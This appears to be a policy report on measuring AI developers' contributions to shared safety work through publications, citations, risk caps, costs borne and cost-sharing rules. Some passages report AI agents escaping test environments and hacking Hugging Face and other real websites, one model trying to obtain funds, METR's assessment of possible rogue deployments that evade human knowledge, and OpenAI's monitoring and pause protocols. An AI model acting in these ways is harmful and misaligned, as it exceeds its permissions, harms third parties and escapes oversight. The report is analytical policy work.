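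The author listed several reasons for caution. The method counts every publication equally, whether it is a post on a company's front page or an entry in an index of papers. OpenAI also seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Anthropic's share could have fallen because its product teams began to post more, even if its safety teams did as much as before. The author has since added that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap.

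A reader also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the study did not cover. The author agreed to include them in a future version. This gap could explain much of Anthropic's decline, especially since the Future of Life Institute's count for the company rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025.

The safety share of a company's publications would be hard to interpret even with complete data, because companies publish little of their research on making their best models more capable. If a company publishes 10 safety papers and 90 others one year, then 10 safety papers and 50 others the next because it withholds more of its work, its safety share rises from 10 to 17 percent although other developers receive no more safety research. This could explain part of Google DeepMind's rise. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and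 colleagues, 2025) found signs that AI companies and universities published less between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

### Counting citations

A citation is at least a sign that somebody read the work. Strauss and colleagues studied 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided it among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI received half a paper and half of its citations. Their totals for all generative-AI research were:

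| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

They also looked separately at 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broader category than safety research as this report defines it, because it includes bias and other everyday faults. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Of the three, only Google DeepMind also had more papers than any of the universities.

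Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73 percent, and it has more citations than all of Anthropic's papers in the table. The database they used, OpenAlex, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta, whose total is probably too low.

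### Small papers, famous companies and missing data

A simple count rewards a company for splitting one good paper into four thin ones. Experts could prevent this by scoring each paper. Stein-Perlman planned to ask safety researchers to do so, but gave up because he expected to have trouble finding them. The workload would be manageable. The Future of Life Institute's count contains 127 items, so if three people each spent an hour on every item, scoring would take 381 hours, or under ten weeks of one person's time. It may be harder to find judges who understand the research and don't work for, or hope to work for, one of the companies.

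Stein-Perlman also doubted that companies deserve most of the credit for their papers. Researchers have the ideas, while the company pays them, gives them access to powerful models and sometimes stops them from publishing. The number of good papers may therefore mainly reflect where good researchers want to work. This matters less for sharing costs than for judging a company's virtue, because other developers receive the same research whoever deserves the credit, and somebody had to pay for it.

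Citations have a different bias, since researchers may cite a paper because they have heard of the company that published it. Strauss and colleagues found that, after controlling for topic, the odds of a paper being among the most cited 1 percent were about 4.5 times as high for company papers as for university papers. The companies' papers may be better, better known, or about models that many people use, and the regression cannot separate these explanations. Counting only citations from rival developers would reduce the problem, because their researchers have less reason to be impressed by a competitor's name. The conference study left the analysis of who cites whom to future work.

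Classifying papers by title also causes errors. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot 2.0* is about testing how well AI agents cooperate, but a keyword search of titles wouldn't find it, which is partly why the 2024 mapping missed it. Reading abstracts helps, and so does publishing every classification so that others can correct it, as the conference study did. Some disagreement will remain because the boundary between safety research and neighbouring subjects such as fairness is unclear.

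A more serious problem is that the counts include some papers that other researchers can't use. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a training method makes a model refuse 99 percent of attempts to get around its safeguards. To check this, outsiders would need the list of attempts, the written principles used in training, the rules for scoring answers and the version of the model that the company tested. The company typically withholds the list and omits the scoring rules. A rival would learn that the method may work, but could not confirm that it does. A count could give full credit only to papers that come with these materials, much as some pacing proposals would count compute as safety compute only if the company published the resulting code and outputs.

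### Research that companies keep back

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives several reasons a company might withhold safety research. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors and perhaps foreign governments. A paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to defeat the defence. Researchers also sometimes don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

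Accounts from insiders suggest that companies withhold a significant amount of research, though none includes a figure. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In July 2025 a former OpenAI employee wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Researchers at Anthropic have said that they are largely free to publish, but that teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

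How to score withheld research depends on why the company withheld it. If the company keeps a finding for its own advantage, a score of zero is fair, because other developers received nothing. If the finding would help attackers, the company may be right not to publish it, but it can still share it privately with other developers and should get credit for doing so. The hardest case is a finding that would make everyone's models both safer and more capable, because publishing it could speed up the development that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

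Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, have an agreement to exchange information privately, but the full text of the agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore don't know how much each company shares, or whether anything happens to a company that shares nothing.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Neither would keep the other's data. The companies have published the findings of an earlier pilot, but a count of papers will miss any later results they keep private. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned, by early 2027, to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's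 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Competition law may limit how much companies share. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. If Anthropic's lawyers are more worried than OpenAI's, Anthropic might share less in private out of legal caution rather than free-riding.

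Research shared privately is a club good. If two of the three developers in the example share a unit of research with each other, it is worth 1.0 to the group, more than if the funder kept it secret but less than if the funder published it. Universities and developers outside the Forum, including the Chinese companies, would get nothing. The Forum could publish how many reports each member supplied without revealing their contents, but members could then inflate their counts with trivial reports. Asking recipients which reports they used would be better.

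### Tools, access and methods that rivals adopt

Developers can also help outside researchers without writing any papers. They can release tools and data, lend staff as mentors, pay for projects or let researchers examine their models closely. The Future of Life Institute listed this support for each company in 2026:

| Developer | Mentoring | Grants and credits | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
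| Anthropic | Its own four-month fellowship; mentors for the MATS training programme | Usually $1,000 of free model use | A few partners that test models before release |
| OpenAI | Mentors for MATS | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 of free model use | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors for MATS | A fund of $5–15 million a year | Possible for researchers with grants |
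| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators, before release |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | None found | None found | Anyone can download their models |

Paper counts mostly miss the help that developers give other researchers. For example, developers' employees mentor some participants in MATS, which trains new safety researchers and led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Similarly, if a university team makes a discovery by studying a model that a company released, the university gets the credit.

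The last row of the table contains three of the four developers with no safety papers in the Future of Life Institute's count. These companies let people download their models, so outsiders can study the models' internal workings, which customers of Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do with those companies' best models. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. The companies may have done this for commercial reasons, but their motives are irrelevant if a contribution is what others receive. An output measure would have to count these releases for something, even though they may also add to the risk by giving criminals the models.

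Earlier, in 2024, *AI labs can boost external safety research* listed what companies had shared besides papers. Google DeepMind had published its small Gemma models, tools for interpreting them, and materials for repeating some of its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had let outsiders train some of its models further and had given a few safety researchers early access to GPT-4. Microsoft and xAI had nothing on the list. Neither this list nor the Future of Life Institute's table includes an estimate of how much research the help made possible.

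The most direct output measure would be how many rivals use a developer's safety methods, but nobody seems to have collected this. A researcher could list safety methods, find out who first published each one, and search other companies' model cards and technical reports for signs of use. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* already gives a possible example, mentioning that critics might call some of OpenAI's work derivative of Anthropic's, including its policy of tying safeguards to how capable a model is. An adoption measure would credit Anthropic for this. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published similar policies, but regulations in the United States and Europe also pushed them to do so, which makes it hard to know how much credit Anthropic should get.

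Human feedback is probably the most widely adopted method. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early paper on it in 2017, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The simplest rule is to credit the companies that employed the researchers at the time, since those companies paid for the work.

Rivals had a commercial reason to adopt human feedback. They would have much less reason to adopt a method that lowers the risk of a catastrophe but makes a model slower or more expensive, even if it works well. Ranking developers by adoption would therefore favor commercially useful research over the research that is most likely to go undone.

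## Counting risk imposed and cost borne

The number of rivals that adopt a safety method doesn't show whether their models became less dangerous, so some people would instead measure how much danger each developer creates for everyone else. In their view, a developer contributes by imposing little risk or by cutting the risk it used to impose. Others would measure what each developer gives up for safety. Neither group accepts a large safety budget as proof of a contribution, but they would often disagree about the same company. A developer that makes a dangerous model safe with a simple, free fix has cut a lot of risk without bearing any cost, while one that spends a billion dollars on safeguards that fail has borne a heavy cost and cut no risk.

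### A cap on risk

AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, has proposed capping the risk each AI company creates. The cap is one of four ways its researchers described in August 2026 for the US government to slow frontier AI development. The government could also ban capability improvements for a time, set compute minimums for outside customers and open safety research, or stop companies from automating AI research with their newest models, perhaps by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The researchers call these three rules "imperfect proxies" for the real goal of lowering risk. Under the cap, independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set the maximum. For example, a company might have to keep the existential risk it creates, meaning the chance of human extinction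 or an equally permanent disaster, below 1 percent a month.

Suppose developers could switch to algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under a compute limit, a developer that switched would fall behind its rivals, with no extra chips to compensate. Under a risk cap, switching would lower its assessed risk and give it more room to keep working. Its rivals would have the same reason to switch, so the developers could agree to switch together. A risk cap would also let a developer build a more capable model whenever it had a strong safety case. The researchers see this as an advantage because capable models can help with safety research. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), writing a safety case also helps a developer find weak points in its own risk assessment.

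A risk measure counts protection that other measures miss. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report splits the risk from a misaligned model into the probability that something goes wrong, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. In an invented example, if an agent has a 2 percent chance of attempting something catastrophic and safeguards fail half the time, the risk is 1 percent. If better monitoring cuts the failure rate to 10 percent, the risk drops to 0.2 percent. The silent developer, which monitored its agents at great expense and published nothing, would get full credit for this reduction.

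How much a developer has cut its risk is a separate question from how much risk remains. A developer that goes from 3 percent to 2 percent has cut its risk more than one that was at 1 percent all along, but it still imposes twice as much risk. Rewarding only the cut would favour companies that started out reckless.

### Adding up the risks of several developers

Suppose developers A, B and C have a 1, 2 and 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and the three risks are independent. The world escapes only if all three avoid one, so the combined risk is

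1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.059

or about 5.9 percent. This is slightly less than the sum of 6 percent, which counts the cases where two developers both cause a catastrophe more than once.

By the same calculation, a developer that stays at a monthly cap of 1 percent for a year reaches a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4 percent, and six such developers together reach 51.5 percent. The AI Futures researchers offered 1 percent only as an example, but under any cap per company, the total permitted risk grows with the number of companies. To limit the total, a government would need a risk budget for the whole industry and a rule for dividing it.

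Some people would reject any such budget. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this would rule out all frontier development, since no developer can show that its risk is zero.

The risks may also overlap. Suppose A, B and C all sell models that could help a criminal make a biological weapon, and the criminal needs only one of them. The danger would be the same if any one developer withdrew, although the three together create all of it. Anthropic's report covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds given that its rivals exist. In this example, a measure of contribution that used only marginal risk would count no risk against any of the three.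 Using absolute risk would count the danger against each of them, but their figures would no longer combine by the formula above.

Published research also makes it hard to assign credit. Suppose A discovers a method that halves any developer's risk, and B and C copy it. The combined risk falls from 5.9 to 3.0 percent. C's own risk falls by 1.5 points and A's by only 0.5, so C appears to have contributed three times as much as A, even though A discovered the method. To correct this, assessors would have to credit each reduction to the developer that made it possible, which would require adoption data that nobody seems to have collected.

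### Why assessors disagree

Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than 1 percentage point. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The figures appear to come from a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023, in which 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 11 people who were worried about AI studied and debated the question for eight weeks.

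If two assessors disagreed by the same ratio about one developer's risk next month, one might estimate 0.01 percent and the other 2.5 percent. The higher estimate is about two and a half times the AI Futures researchers' example cap, so the developer would have to stop under that assessor but could carry on with the same models under the other.

The monthly figure also depends on when the risk occurs. The study's question covered the period to 2100, and a 25 percent risk spread evenly from 2023 until then is about 0.03 percent a month, far below the cap. If all of the risk falls in the two years when a single leading developer first builds AI that could escape human control, that developer's risk is 1.2 percent a month.

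Lohn thinks a single probability is a poor way to express this kind of risk because it mixes chance with ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, a reasonable guess at the probability of rolling a star is one third. But only one of the six faces is certain to have a star, and as many as four could. Lohn uses the terms Belief for the probability the evidence supports (1/6 here) and Plausibility for the highest probability it doesn't rule out (4/6).

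Whether a risk cap applied to Belief or Plausibility would decide who passes it. Lohn describes two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. One is sure of the figure, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25 percent. The other knows almost nothing, so Belief is 0.1 percent and Plausibility is 99.7 percent. Under a 1 percent cap on Belief, a developer could pass because nobody understood its models. Under the same cap on Plausibility, a developer would have to produce evidence of safety before continuing, but probably no frontier developer could produce enough.

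AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of existential risk estimates in policy, especially when the policy is costly and affects some parties more than others. A risk cap is such a policy because it could stop one company but not its rival.

One way to handle disagreement between assessors is to have the same assessors judge every developer. An assessor who thinks all AI is 250 times as dangerous as a colleague does could still agree that C is three times as risky as A. Estimates of risk may therefore be more useful for comparing developers than for enforcing a fixed limit. The comparison holds only if the disagreement is about AI in general, because disagreement about whether a particular company's safeguards work can also change the ranking.

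The AI Futures researchers concede that risk assessment is subjective, and that this makes a cap more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than their other options. An official who wanted to punish a company could push for a higher risk estimate more easily than for a higher count of its chips. The researchers also say the cap would take more preparation and be hard to do well.

### Risk assessment so far

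Third-party assessment already exists on a small scale. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument using some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). An assessor could therefore reject a developer's case without producing its own risk estimate.

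METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

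That is useful evidence about the industry, but it does little to show which developer imposes more risk. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them.

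A government assessor would depend less on the companies' goodwill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. But the framework it reviewed, which requires a government test before a model's release, lets the developer release the model anyway if the agency misses a deadline. Under the same rule, an understaffed agency could miss its deadlines and leave a risk cap unenforced.

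Developers' own documents do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. That August, Anthropic raised its rating of one misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" without giving a number, so readers cannot tell how close either rating is to 1 percent.

### What a developer gives up

Measuring the cost each company bears does not require estimating the chance of catastrophe. Supporters of this measure see free-riding as a matter of who bears the cost. If a company delays a profitable product because it is unsure the product is safe, it has made a sacrifice, even though the delay uses no chips and produces no papers. Giving up something it wants is also better evidence that a company takes the danger seriously than announcing a budget.

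The cost a developer bears is the value of the compute it diverts to safety, at that compute's best other use, plus the expected loss from delay. If *H* is the number of chip-hours diverted, *v* is what each would have been worth elsewhere, and *D* is the expected loss from delay, then

cost borne = *vH* + *D*

Suppose a developer moves a million GPU-hours to safety. It could rent the same chips from a cloud company for $3 million, but it would have earned $5 million by using its own chips to serve customers, so *vH* is $5 million. The work also delays a product by two weeks, which creates a one in ten chance of losing customers worth $200 million. That makes *D* $20 million and the total $25 million. If the safety work also improves the product, the extra profit is subtracted from the total.

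The loss from delay depends on what rivals do. If every developer waits two weeks, customers have no better product to switch to. This may be why developers hesitate to bind themselves alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic recommends that at certain levels of capability, all developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It does not commit to doing this unilaterally, although an earlier version of its policy made some of the industry-wide recommendations binding on Anthropic alone.

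Giving up compute may set a developer back less than it seems. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, a developer that gave up a fifth of all its compute would lose about one month, and one that gave up half would lose just over three. ChinaTalk also argues that if American developers slowed down, their lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese rivals. A month probably matters more between two American developers, because they are closer together.

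### OpenAI's monitoring and its pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives a public example of these costs. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

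OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The overhead as a share of the company's total R&D compute depends on how much of that compute is monitored, which OpenAI did not publish. If the monitored work took a tenth of the total, the overhead would equal 2 percent of it; if it took four tenths, 8 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of all its AI R&D compute. OpenAI also said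 that the overhead varies substantially from one kind of work to another. OpenAI says that it will not bill customers for the overhead, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026), so at least at first the company bears the cost.

The cost of the pause is harder to judge. OpenAI's statement described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quoted the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that it was "very far from everything running back to normal". But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, about a month after the 7 August finding. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI originally planned to release the model, so they can't tell how long the delay was.

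Research also continued during the pause. OpenAI (2026) reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which it linked to wider use of its coding agent. OpenAI may have moved some chips from the paused runs to smaller experiments, in which case it lost only the difference in value between the two uses. That difference may still be big, because a count of experiments doesn't show how large or useful each one was.

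### Whom these costs help

For collective safety, it matters whether anyone besides OpenAI gains from what it gave up:

| What OpenAI paid for | Who else gains |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | People and companies that its agents might otherwise harm; rivals only if they learn how the system works |
| Isolated test environments | The same people and companies |
| The training pause | The public, if slower progress leaves more time to prepare; rivals, which can catch up |
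| Investigating the break-in | Other developers, if OpenAI publishes what it learned |
| Alignment research | Other developers, if OpenAI publishes it |

In August OpenAI promised a technical report on the break-in, more detail about its monitoring and more of its alignment research. Publishing these would take very little effort compared with the work itself, but almost all of the benefit to rivals would come from publication.

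Part of the cost was also for repairing OpenAI's own failure. A carmaker pays to recall cars with a brake fault, but few people would call the recall a contribution to the safety of other companies' cars. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Measured by cost borne, OpenAI therefore did more than Anthropic that month, partly because its agents had attacked somebody. A company that had spent the money two years earlier and avoided the accident would have had lower costs in August and a better claim to credit. Measuring costs over several years, and excluding what each developer spends cleaning up after its own accidents, would reduce this problem.

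### The price of disclosure

Admitting a failure uses almost no compute but can be very useful to other developers. Harrison Dupré writes that Anthropic and Meta discovered similar breaches of their own after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Zvi says the events at OpenAI triggered Anthropic's review, which covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites.

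A company that discloses its own incidents takes on legal and reputational risk. Members of the US Congress led by Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic demanding information about the incidents, then complained that it had failed to answer fully. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were only three, and how one of its models tried to obtain funds. Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some conversations with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web reported this under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Zvi criticized much of the report but credited Anthropic with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

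Outside evaluators expose companies to similar risk, and the terms of METR's pilot suggest that companies take it seriously. Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce it. Companies could also remove their non-public information from the public report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. These terms made taking part less risky for companies, but the public also learned less.

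It would be better to give developers credit for disclosure itself, whatever the report contains, than to count this exposure as an expected loss, as with delay. The expected loss is largest for the company with the worst failures, because a developer with a clean record risks little by publishing it. Without credit for disclosure, a developer that searches its records and reports three break-ins will look more dangerous than one that never searched. Lohn's distinction between Belief and Plausibility would help assessors avoid this mistake. For the developer that never searched, Belief in its danger is low because there is no evidence against it, but Plausibility is high because it has not ruled anything out.

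### Waste, cheap methods and private figures

The main objection to counting cost is that it rewards inefficiency. Suppose developers A and B each halve the risk from their agents. A spends $100 million a year. B finds a way to do it for $5 million a year and tells everyone how. By cost borne, A contributes 20 times as much as B. If A then adopts B's method, A's measured contribution falls by 95 percent, although its agents are as safe as before.

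Defenders of the measure can reply that A has no reason to waste $100 million unless the credit is worth more than that to it. They can also limit the comparison to developers that have reached the same standard of safety, and compare only how heavy the burden was for each. Or they can credit each developer with what an efficient company would have paid, which is $5 million for both, and also credit B with the $95 million a year that its discovery saves A. This gives B the larger contribution, as it should. But the last two replies require someone to judge how safe each developer has become, which the cost measure was supposed to avoid.

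A company can get the same credit while spending less by exaggerating its costs, because only the company knows them. OpenAI gave no dollar figure for its "great cost". Experts estimated that the compute it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, and Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders could not know the total. This was one of the simpler costs to estimate. To estimate the cost of the pause, an outsider would have to know what the paused models would have earned without it, but OpenAI never announced when it would have released them.

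Auditors could remove some of the guesswork by checking the chip-hours and valuing them all at the market rental price. They could record delays in days rather than dollars. The dollar figure would then in effect be a measure of inputs, and it would leave out delays, although crediting such sacrifices was a main reason for counting cost.

Regulators could also learn a developer's costs from its choices. Suppose a rule requires every developer either to pause training for two weeks or to pay $50 million into a fund for public safety research. A developer would probably pay if it expected the pause to cost more than $50 million, and pause otherwise. It would not have to disclose its finances, and the payments would fund research that every developer can use.

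## How the ranking of developers changes with the measure

A rule that makes each developer either pause for two weeks or pay $50 million requires the same of a small company as of Google. Anyone who objects has to say what each company should contribute instead, which means comparing the companies. A comparison needs a numerator (what to count), a denominator (the total to divide it by) and a rule for how much each developer owes. People who accept the same figures can still disagree about which developer is the most generous if they make one of these choices differently.

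### One company, five safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal for compute disclosure with figures for a hypothetical company. Capability research takes 64 percent of the company's compute, other R&D takes 4 percent, classifiers that look for misuse take 4 percent and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose requests the company later trains on, so Dean and Larsen add it to the capability total.

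Suppose that all of the other R&D is safety research. The company could then truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D (4) | All compute (100) | 4.0% |
| Other R&D (4) | Compute in use (93) | 4.3% |
| Other R&D (4) | R&D compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Other R&D and misuse classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8.0% |
| Other R&D and misuse classifiers (8) | R&D compute and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

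Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its AI R&D compute, so the comparable figure here is 5.9 percent.

Dividing safety compute by all compute penalises companies with many customers. If the example company doubled its compute to serve new customers without changing its research, its safety share of all compute would fall from 4 to 2 percent, while its safety share of R&D compute would stay at 5.9 percent. Dividing by R&D compute instead favours companies that do little research of any kind. The misuse classifiers, like the silent developer's monitoring, fit better in a measure of risk or cost than in a measure of shared research.

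Pacing inflates contributions measured as a share of R&D compute. In Dean and Larsen's paced version of this company, other R&D rises from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, but from 5.9 to 36.7 percent of R&D compute.

For real companies, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025, about 46 percent of Google's working AI chips. A safety programme that used 5 percent of DeepMind's compute would therefore use about 2.3 percent of Google's. Roughly half of Meta's AI chips likewise run other parts of its business, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the total depends on whether it includes the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon use to run the two developers' models for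 customers. Epoch AI says this choice may change its estimates for the two companies by 10 to 25 percent.

### Three developers, four measures

Now take three invented developers, again called A, B and C, with compute in arbitrary units:

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | |
| Safety compute | 60 | 40 | 20 | A, B, C |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 6% | 10% | 20% | C, B, A |
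| Fraction of safety work published | 10% | 25% | 100% | |
| Published safety compute | 6 | 10 | 20 | C, B, A |
| Release delay for safety | 3 months | None | 1 month | A, C, B |

A uses as much compute for safety research as B and C together, but comes last by safety share because its total R&D compute is so large. A would have to use 200 units for safety to match C's 20 percent share, which is twice C's entire R&D compute. C could match A's 60 units only by using 60 percent of its R&D compute for safety.

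C's lead in published research is less secure, because A could match C by publishing a third of its safety work instead of a tenth. This would take A very little compute.

The ranking by delay measures how many months each developer delayed its releases, not how much it lost by waiting. B ranks last because it delayed no releases, but a developer would get the same score whether its models were ready on time or it had skipped its safety tests.

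### Each developer's share of the risk

These four measures leave out how much danger each developer creates. We can include it by assuming that a developer's risk is proportional to the R&D compute it spends on anything other than safety. Nobody has shown that this assumption is true.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-safety R&D compute | 940 | 360 | 80 |
| Share of the risk | 68% | 26% | 6% |
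| Share of the safety compute | 50% | 33% | 17% |

A now looks like the free-rider, since it creates two thirds of the risk but does half of the safety research. C's share of the research is almost three times its share of the risk.

Risk may rise faster than compute if danger comes mostly from the most capable models. For example, if risk is proportional to the square of non-safety compute, A creates 87 percent of the risk, B 13 percent and C less than 1 percent.

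Risk may also depend on what a developer has learned about safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, safety knowledge builds up over time and scales the hazard down, so two labs with the same capability compute can impose different risks. If A's knowledge has halved its risk and the other two have no such advantage, the risk shares become 52, 40 and 9 percent (they sum to 101 because of rounding). A is then doing roughly its share, and B, with 40 percent of the risk and 33 percent of the safety research, is furthest behind. An assessor would need to know how well each company's safety methods work to choose between these versions.

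### Four rules for dividing the cost

Knowing what each developer has done does not settle what it owes. Suppose that the 120 units of safety compute are the right total, and that A has 50 percent of the industry's revenue, B has 40 percent and C has 10 percent. Four common rules would divide the total as follows:

| Rule | A owes | B owes | C owes | Who falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | C, by 20 |
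| Ability to pay (by R&D compute) | 80 | 32 | 8 | A, by 20 |
| Responsibility for risk (by non-safety R&D compute) | 82 | 31 | 7 | A, by 22 |
| Benefit received (by revenue) | 60 | 48 | 12 | B, by 8 |
| *What each actually does* | *60* | *40* | *20* | |

Each developer falls short under at least one rule but can cite another in its defense. If the companies negotiated the rule, A would presumably argue for equal shares and C for shares based on responsibility.

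**Equal shares** favour the largest developer. They are simple and require no data on compute or risk, but C would have to give up 40 percent of its R&D compute and A only 4 percent. A small company might reasonably conclude that joining would take too much of its compute.

**Ability to pay** favours small developers and is common in climate change debates over which countries should cut emissions. According to *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024), people usually measure a country's ability by its economic output. Critics object that this ignores how the country became rich. The same objection applies to AI developers, because a company that grew rich by neglecting safety would owe no more than an equally rich company that had been careful.

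Ability is also hard to measure. If OpenAI owed $100 million under such a rule, Anthropic would owe about $42 million based on reported spending on cloud computing in 2025, but $68 million based on Epoch AI's estimates of the chips each company was using at the end of that year. Based on electrical power, it would owe $74 million, though the power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. A rule that averaged compute over a year would remove part of the difference between the spending and chip figures.

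**Responsibility** favours developers that do little capability research or have good safeguards. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) states the principle that countries contributing most to a problem should take the largest share of the burden. In the table, responsibility gives almost the same result as ability to pay because both rules use compute. The results would differ more if assessors had a better measure of risk. For example, if A's risk were halved, A would owe 62 units instead of 82.

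In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for 24 kinds of AI risk. For nearly all of these risks, the median rating put developers of general-purpose AI between "highly" and "primarily" responsible. The experts gave governments and other governance bodies a similarly high rating. These ratings help divide the cost between developers and everyone else, but not among the developers themselves.

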